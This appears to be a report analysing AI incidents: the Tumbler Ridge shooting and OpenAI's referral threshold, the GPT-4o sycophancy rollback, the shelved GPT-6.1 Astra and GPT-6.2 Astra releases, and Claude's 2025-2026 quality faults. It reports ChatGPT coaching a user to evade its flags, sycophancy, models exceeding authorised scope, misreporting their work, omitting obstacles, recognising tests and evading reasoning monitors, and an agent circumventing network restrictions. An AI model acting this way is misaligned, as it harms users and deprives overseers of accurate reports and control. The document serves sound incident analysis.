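The November report is one of a series. In August 2025 Anthropic described a pattern of extortion-style hacking with Claude, which it called "vibe hacking". People still directed that work closely, so readers could see how much the human role had shrunk within a few months. Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, links that report to 37 of Anthropic's labels for such groups.

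Periodic reports like these are useful for spotting new methods, but they are a poor measure of how common misuse is. A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. A longer list of groups could mean more misuse or better detection. A group that loses its Claude accounts can also move to another company's model, or to one whose weights anyone can download, where Anthropic would not see what it did. Partly for this reason, developers have agreed to share threat information, as a later section describes.

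### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence. Staff reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not contact the police. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

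About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that people suing the company claim two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

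That claim is still an allegation, but it could be true even if OpenAI applied its threshold correctly, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. The automated system had flagged the account, and people had read the conversations and raised the question of whether to contact the police. Any failure was therefore in the rule they used or in how they applied it.

After the ban, the user switched to a second ChatGPT account and told the chatbot what had happened to the first. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged her earlier conversations and advised her on how to word violent requests to avoid being flagged again. It refused some of her later requests, but often complied when she repeated or reworded them.

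These details come from the magazine Mother Jones, whose reporter read large parts of the chat history and spoke to people who knew of its contents. A later article in the series, *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

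If the reporting is accurate, this was both misuse and a model-release failure, because the chatbot's safeguards also failed. The two problems need separate corrections, since closing accounts does not fix a chatbot that helps users get around its own safeguards, and fixing the chatbot would not have informed the police about a user who had already alarmed OpenAI's staff.

On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after her name became public. OpenAI has not answered questions about whether any of its systems had flagged that account before the attack.

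### OpenAI's changes and the government's response

OpenAI confirmed the 2025 ban on 20 February. Canadian ministers met the company four days later, and on 26 February Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. Her letter covers four areas:

- **Referral to police.** OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.
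- **Police contacts.** OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, so that a referral arrives quickly.
- **Returning users.** The company will strengthen its detection of people who come back after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous. It will also periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.
- **Users in distress.** ChatGPT will direct users to support services in their own country or region.

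O'Leary adds that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. She writes that work on the new criteria began "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI started loosening its threshold before the shooting. She does not mention any review of the accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to refer this account before the shooting. However, she attributes the changed decision partly to "continued learnings", so it is unclear whether the criteria in force before February would have led to a referral. A developer that changes its threshold should review the cases that narrowly missed the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

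The federal government initially relied on OpenAI's voluntary commitments. Owen and Hayes argue in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should immediately bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law. In September, after the first Mother Jones report on the chats, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

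Relations between OpenAI and the province worsened over the year. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. In September, Eby accused the company of walking away from mediation and said this had led to 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in California later that month.

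Evidence on whether OpenAI's safeguards improved is limited. On 14 April, seven weeks after the letter, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics during a conversation of about 20 minutes, before its safeguards appeared to take effect again. One conversation can't show how often this happens, and this one tested only the chatbot's refusals, not whether OpenAI's reviewers would now refer such an account to the police.

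### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

The police can combine a developer's report with information that the developer lacks, which is a strong reason for a lower reporting threshold. Castanet reports that police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. She had also used the gaming platform Roblox to create a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. According to Mother Jones, US prosecutors allege that someone in Washington state gave her advice and money through Discord messages during the last six months. That person has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI's reviewers had only her chats, which a police officer who knew about the earlier visits might have taken more seriously.

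But the visits also show that police contact does not always prevent an attack. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025, or whether their response would have prevented the attack eight months later.

OpenAI originally argued against reporting more people because wrongly reporting someone can harm them. An unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, the company told Global News (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). The visit can also become dangerous if officers arrive expecting violence. Some users who describe violence to chatbots are writing crime novels. Others share suicidal thoughts or angry fantasies that they would not act on, and some of them may stop looking for help if they think the police could read what they write.

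False alarms add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service has 200 million users, of whom 200 are planning an attack. Under a strict threshold, its reviewers report 120 of the 200 and one in every 100,000 other users, which makes about 2,000 false alarms. Under a lower threshold, they report 180 of the 200 and one in every 10,000 others, which makes about 20,000 false alarms.

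| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People planning an attack whom the service reports | 120 | 180 |
| Other people whom the service reports | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of reports that concern a planned attack | About 1 in 18 | About 1 in 112 |

The lower threshold catches 60 more people who are planning an attack, but it also produces 18,000 more reports about people who aren't, or 300 for each additional planner caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the police respond to a report. A false alarm does limited harm if a trained officer checks existing records and then calls a family doctor, but 18,000 more false alarms will do a great deal of harm if every report sends armed police to a house. The reports could also overwhelm the police, who would then have less time for the 180 about people who are planning an attack.

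The calculation is about a threshold applied to every user, but the disputed decision at OpenAI concerned a much smaller group. Staff had already read this user's conversations, banned her for violence and argued over whether to call the police. Planned attacks should be far more common among such cases than among all users, so a lower threshold for them would cause fewer false alarms for each attack it caught. OpenAI could, for example, send every case in which a reviewer recommends a referral to an outside specialist, who would then decide. This would do little about users whom reviewers never notice, but it would address the disagreement of June 2025 with only a modest loss of privacy for everyone else.

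O'Leary promised the Canadian government "transparency" about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals, the share that police judged worth pursuing, and the number of times management overruled a reviewer who wanted to make a referral. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria are too strict or too loose.

OpenAI argues in court that it had no legal duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports. It also argues that conversations with chatbots have the same free-speech protection as books and video games.

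OpenAI's lawyers also say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That may help OpenAI in court, where a duty to warn could depend on an identifiable victim. But it is a poor guide to when a developer should refer a user to police, since OpenAI's own revised criteria allow for users who never name a target.

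### Chat records as evidence

A developer can usually explain a fault in its model without exposing any particular customer. This is harder in a misuse case, where the evidence is largely a record of what one person wrote. Anthropic avoided the problem by describing the attackers as a group and not naming the victims. OpenAI could not, because the police had already named the shooter and the dispute was about what her messages said.

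The attorney general said, when she announced the province's lawsuit, that OpenAI had shared the second account with the police but refused to give the chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately and ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

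OpenAI asked the California court to keep the chats sealed, citing the RCMP's continuing investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy considerations in British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December 2026, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports. No Canadian authority had formally asked her to seal the documents, the province opposed sealing them, and much of the material had already appeared in the press. She allowed OpenAI to hide only one name and instructions for making explosives or other weapons.

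Her distinction would also work for a developer's own post-incident review. Weapons instructions are dangerous in anyone's hands, so a developer has good reason to remove them. Without quoting the user, it can still publish how its staff handled the case: when the system flagged the account, how many people reviewed it, what they recommended, who made the final decision and which part of the threshold the case failed to meet. O'Leary's letter gives the threshold and the outcome but leaves out who decided and whether the reviewers agreed. The public learned about the disagreement from a newspaper.

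## A failed model release: the GPT-4o rollback

Unlike the misuse described above, a failed model release can harm people without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published that account on 2 May. Its first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, while staff were still removing the update.

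### What changed in training

To make an update, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers, then improves it through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights each one.

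The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

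Invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 4, while user feedback gives them 3 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80 per cent of the combined score, the candid answer scores higher, 7 to 5. If it makes up only half, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5, and training starts to favour flattery. Neither signal has changed, and user feedback may still help catch answers that are wrong.

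OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but that the combination may have caused the fault. A developer that tests changes separately therefore has to repeat its behaviour tests on the combined model, and those tests have to measure the relevant behaviour.

### What the checks showed

OpenAI did check the combined model in several ways before the launch:

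| Check | How it works | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Staff run the model on prepared sets of test questions | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| User trial (A/B test) | A small number of users try the new model, and staff compare ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
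| Safety evaluations | The model must pass tests that mostly concern malicious users, with others on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |

Only some of these checks could block a release. The safety evaluations could, but they mostly covered malicious use, and a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intent. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

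OpenAI's most formal release rules, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covered other dangers. They came out on 15 April, nine days before the update began to reach users, and require safeguards before release for models that reach a high level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it is severe, measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. Flattery that slowly distorts someone's judgement doesn't fit these criteria well. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy, but the company had no release test to enforce this.

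### A warning without a measurement

The only sign of trouble before the launch that OpenAI reported was the expert testers' vague unease. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester explicitly flagged it in this update, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's evaluations and user trial both looked good, so it had to decide whether the testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched because the trial users liked the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

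The decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI does not say how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about an update that turned out to be fine. If testers object to every new model, their objections do little to help identify a bad one. A developer can learn how well testers' objections predict problems by recording them before launch and comparing them with what users later report.

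OpenAI could also have tried to measure the behavior behind the unease. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user describes a reckless plan, or in which two users take opposite sides of the same quarrel, then counted how often the old and new versions endorsed the plan or agreed with both sides. This would have delayed the launch, but the delay would have done little harm. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, so few customers could have been waiting for it.

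The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test because average ratings can hide a serious fault. Suppose users like 70 per cent of the old model's answers. They like 74 per cent of the new model's answers in most conversations, but only 40 per cent in the 2 per cent of conversations where its agreement does harm. The average still rises to about 73 per cent. Sycophancy is even harder to detect because users may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their bad idea. More ratings of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

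Users also rate answers before most of the consequences appear. Someone who asks whether to stop speaking to a relative can rate the answer within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its first account, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

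### How OpenAI noticed and reversed the fault

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Users had also noticed the problem, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

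Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick because it didn't require replacing the model, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. On Monday, staff began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday in which Sam Altman said that free users had the old model back and paid users would follow, hopefully that day. The episode therefore lasted about five days, from the start of the update's release to the end of the rollback.

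OpenAI could roll the update back because it hosts ChatGPT itself and had not published the model's weights. But a rollback does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. OpenAI described the previous GPT-4o as more balanced, but that version may also have been sycophantic to a lesser degree, since staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o.

A release failure also spreads faster than misuse. The hackers who misused Claude had to work on each target, whereas an update to a popular chatbot reaches everyone within a day or two. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people in a week. A trial with 50,000 users would have about a 61 per cent chance of including no one whom the fault would seriously harm. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident give no estimate of how many people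 were harmed.

Releasing updates more slowly would expose fewer users to a fault before the developer finds it. OpenAI established the fault in GPT-4o through two days of monitoring, after every user already had the model. If it had stopped at 5 per cent of users for those two days, it would still have had feedback from about 25 million people, and the other 475 million would have kept the old version. But most users would wait a few days longer for any improvements or fixes in an update.

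### How the second account differed from the first

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about what went wrong. On 29 April, OpenAI said it had made the mistake of focusing too much on short-term feedback in training. It promised to refine its training, expand its evaluations, let more users test models before release and give people more control over ChatGPT's personality. It did not mention the expert testers or its decision to launch despite their unease.

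On 2 May OpenAI added both, along with the training changes and the timeline. These details show a failure of release decisions as much as of training. Better reward signals would not have helped staff decide what to do when testers' judgments conflicted with the ratings. Letting users choose among personalities would not protect those who chose the flattering one.

Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The first account may still have been reasonable. OpenAI published it before the rollback was complete, when users mainly needed to know that the company had found the fault and was removing it, and Altman had said that more would follow. But a developer that knows its testers raised concerns should at least say early that it is reviewing the decision to release. Otherwise, readers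 who see only the first account will think the problem was purely technical.

The second account still leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone argued against it, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers had a say in the launch or only gave comments to the people who did.

### The new release rules and whether OpenAI kept them

In May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. The most important was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or people's judgement, even when user trials look good. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have stopped the April update because of the testers' unease, though someone would still have had to decide how much unease was enough.

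The company also said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations and user trials
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who volunteer to give feedback
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Public evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises is incomplete. Later in May, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for its test results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists the hub's four categories at launch: harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the order of priority among instructions. Sycophancy was not included, but OpenAI may run tests that it does not publish, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it had added sycophancy to its internal checks.

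The evidence on smaller updates is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* accompanied a revision of a model already in ChatGPT and reported safety evaluations on subjects including mental health, with the first tests designed specifically for users under 18. By contrast, OpenAI admitted that in April 2025 even its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

Behavioural tests had also become a substantial part of the checks on major models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship model, has sections on hallucination, obeying restrictions and avoiding deception of users. One test examines what the model does when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also released the model in stages, starting with selected cybersecurity customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.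 The company did this mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, but a staged release also limits how many people encounter unexpected faults in its behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI stopped

The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch comes from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, in October 2026. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release because the model had not met OpenAI's safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

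GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and try to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

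The model had also improved in a way OpenAI wanted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The improvement and the fault may be related, because an agent that tries harder to get past obstacles will sometimes get past one that its user put there on purpose. In the GPT-4o update, too, the quality that users liked in the trial was closely tied to the fault. A sharp improvement in one measure is therefore a reason to check what else the same change could have made worse.

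In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had measured the fault. Its staff could compare the new model with the old one on tests of the behaviour that worried them, so they did not have to weigh an impression against quantitative results.

Whether this was a near miss depends on which part of the process one looks at. A model that exceeded its authority and misreported its work was perhaps weeks from release and could foreseeably have caused incidents for customers, which meets the definition of a near miss. But developers run pre-release tests to find models that should not be released. If every rejected model counted as a near miss, a careful developer would report more of them than a careless one, and the count would be misleading. There is also no sign that luck played a part, unlike in the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied.

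The case looks like a success to the people who decide on releases, but it is closer to a near miss for those who train the models, because their work produced an unintended regression. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, which is the right response in either case. A developer should record how late it found such a fault and which checks the model had already passed. If only the last check caught the fault, the earlier ones need improvement.

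The decision to shelve the release is consistent with OpenAI's promise of May 2025, but the company might have made it anyway. It was under unusual pressure, having just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press reports don't include the bar or the model's scores, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. Shelving a release protects only customers, since a developer can keep training and testing the model internally.

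### The same faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back the earlier model because it failed to stay within scope and because of how it told users about its work. The new model appears to have done better at staying within scope than at telling users about its work.

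According to the system card's overview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those that measure agents' work. But both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that can't open one of five files it was asked to summarise might deliver a summary without mentioning that file. Every sentence may be true, but the user will still be misled. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page headed "Blocker Deception", apparently OpenAI's name for this behaviour.

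This is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The regression may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged that other safeguards made up for it, since it says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Doing worse than the previous model on honest reporting therefore does not automatically block a release. The comparison in the overview is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

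The fault matters more in a model that does research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement capability, and the card lists misleading accounts of experiments as one way such a model could corrupt later research. An agent that leaves out a failed step could cause this harm without intending to sabotage the work.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it can pass a release check and still misbehave for customers. In thezvi's judgement, similar scores therefore indicate that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI partly shares the concern about the tests. In September it added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card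 saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Judging a new model only against its predecessor also allows quality to decline gradually. If a developer lets each model score up to two points worse than the last, it can lose ten points over five releases without breaking its rule. The developer therefore also needs a fixed minimum score. The comparison is still useful because it catches a sudden drop that leaves a model above that minimum. The developer should set both criteria before it sees the new model's results, when nobody is yet under pressure to meet a launch date.

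## An operational failure: Claude's degraded answers in 2025

A model that has passed its release tests can still give bad answers if the software or computers that run it have a fault. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made Claude's answers worse for some users, although the model itself had not changed. The main source is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September.

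### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so a change that is harmless on one can be damaging on another.

The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some ordinary, short requests to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones.

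The output fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. To write each token, a model gives every candidate a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so a Thai word might appear in the answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code.

The compiler fault had a longer history, starting in December 2024, when staff noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. Staff added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took the workaround out, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. The code used a shortcut to find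 the most probable tokens quickly, and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made that shortcut return completely wrong results.

| Fault | Dates | Share of requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and completed it by 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Corrected routing rules |
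| Output | 25–28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4 | No figure | Rollback of the change, and a new test for unexpected characters |
| Compiler | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure | Rollback, then an exact method in place of the shortcut, at a small cost in efficiency |

Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. Without figures for the output and compiler faults, outsiders can't tell which of the three did the most damage.

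### How a small share of requests reached many users

The routing fault initially affected less than 1 per cent of requests, but about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Most of the gap arises because users send many requests. If each request has a chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* requests goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.8 per cent, that chance is about 8 per cent for 10 requests, 30 per cent for 45 and 55 per cent for 100, and a programming agent can send 100 requests quickly. The share of misrouted requests also rose well above 0.8 per cent at the end of August, which affected more users.

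The requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose a user makes 100 requests in ten conversations of ten, and each conversation stays on one server. Only about 8 per cent of users then get any bad answers, instead of 55 per cent, but those users get about ten each instead of one or two. This helps explain why some people reported that Claude had become much worse while others saw nothing wrong.

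A developer that grades severity by the share of requests affected would have rated this fault as low severity for most of August. It should also count the users affected and how many of them got several bad answers in a row.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August. A popular service always gets some complaints, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. By then the other two faults were appearing. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and together the symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in how traffic was distributed.

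The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that engineers who discussed the review emphasized how hard it is to serve a model on three hardware platforms.

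Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a stray character into a program may see the error message and correct the line. It then passes the benchmark task, although a user watching would have seen the mistake.

Privacy rules also slowed the engineers down. Anthropic limits their access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't look at the answers people were complaining about. A developer should not give up this protection to debug faster, and it may not need to. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 ordinary answers and one in 100 misrouted answers. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, a million requests produce about 1,070 complaints instead of 1,000, an increase that could be mistaken for normal variation. But if every complaint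 is labelled with the type of server that produced the answer, staff can see that one group draws complaints at ten times the rate of the rest, without reading any conversations. The label has to record something relevant to the fault; sorting complaints by country, for example, would not have revealed the routing fault.

Users learned about the faults in stages. Willison quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August, dates that match the output fault. By then the routing fault had been running for three weeks. On 9 September, a notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two faults as resolved, including the one in routing. However, the later review says only that the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, so the notice may have been premature for some users. On 12 September the company promised a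 technical review the following week, which it published on schedule.

### The corrections Anthropic promised

Besides the test for unexpected characters, Anthropic promised three corrections:

- more sensitive evaluations that can better tell a working version of the system from a broken one
- continuous quality evaluations on the live systems that serve customers
- better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

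Problems are easier to identify after an operational failure than after a bad release, because the model hasn't changed. Staff can send the same prompts to a server they trust and to one they suspect, and a consistent difference points to a fault in the suspect server. OpenAI had no such reference for its GPT-4o update, since the new model was supposed to answer differently. A rollback is also more reliable after an operational failure, because it returns users to a model that was working properly.

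Anthropic named no owners or deadlines in public, so outsiders have to judge the corrections by what happened next.

### The same weaknesses in spring 2026

An engineer on the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the team had introduced a fault on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back two days later, as soon as they found it.

The problems that spring lasted much longer. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

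- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort that Claude puts into reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
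- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April, it told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Several weaknesses from 2025 had returned:

| Weakness in 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overlapping faults looked like random variation | Recurred, with each change affecting different users at different times |
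| Evaluations missed the decline | Recurred; staff who used the product did not reproduce it at first either |
| Staff could not distinguish early complaints from the usual ones | Recurred, although the investigation began in early March |
| A workaround hid a deeper bug | Recurred in another form, as two unrelated experiments hid the lost-reasoning bug from staff |
| Chips differed from one another | Not a cause |
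| Privacy rules limited engineers' access | Anthropic does not mention this |

The corrections made in 2025 may still have helped where they applied. Anthropic says that in 2026 its staff could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected. The new faults were in the software between the model and the user, which server tests would not cover. Continuously testing Claude Code exactly as customers receive it might have found them sooner, if the tests were sensitive enough.

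Small drops in quality are hard to detect. In the January discussion, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, said of a daily public test of Claude Code that appeared to use 50 tasks that they would have used 300 and run them five or ten times a day. If Claude normally solves 70 per cent of such tasks, chance alone typically moves a 50-task score by six or seven percentage points, which would hide a three-point drop. Running 300 tasks five times gives 1,500 attempts and reduces that variation to about one point.

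Anthropic's new corrections in April addressed this gap. More staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and every change to its system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations. Changes that might reduce quality would get a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the lost reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is better evidence than a promise, but a test on one known bug does not show how many others the reviewer would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

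All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, which led some to suspect that Anthropic was rationing computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's admission that demand had strained its infrastructure. Anthropic denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose. The bugs can explain much of the decline without any rationing, but the lower default deliberately sacrificed some quality for speed, so the denial holds for the models but not for the product.

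### Complaints as a warning signal

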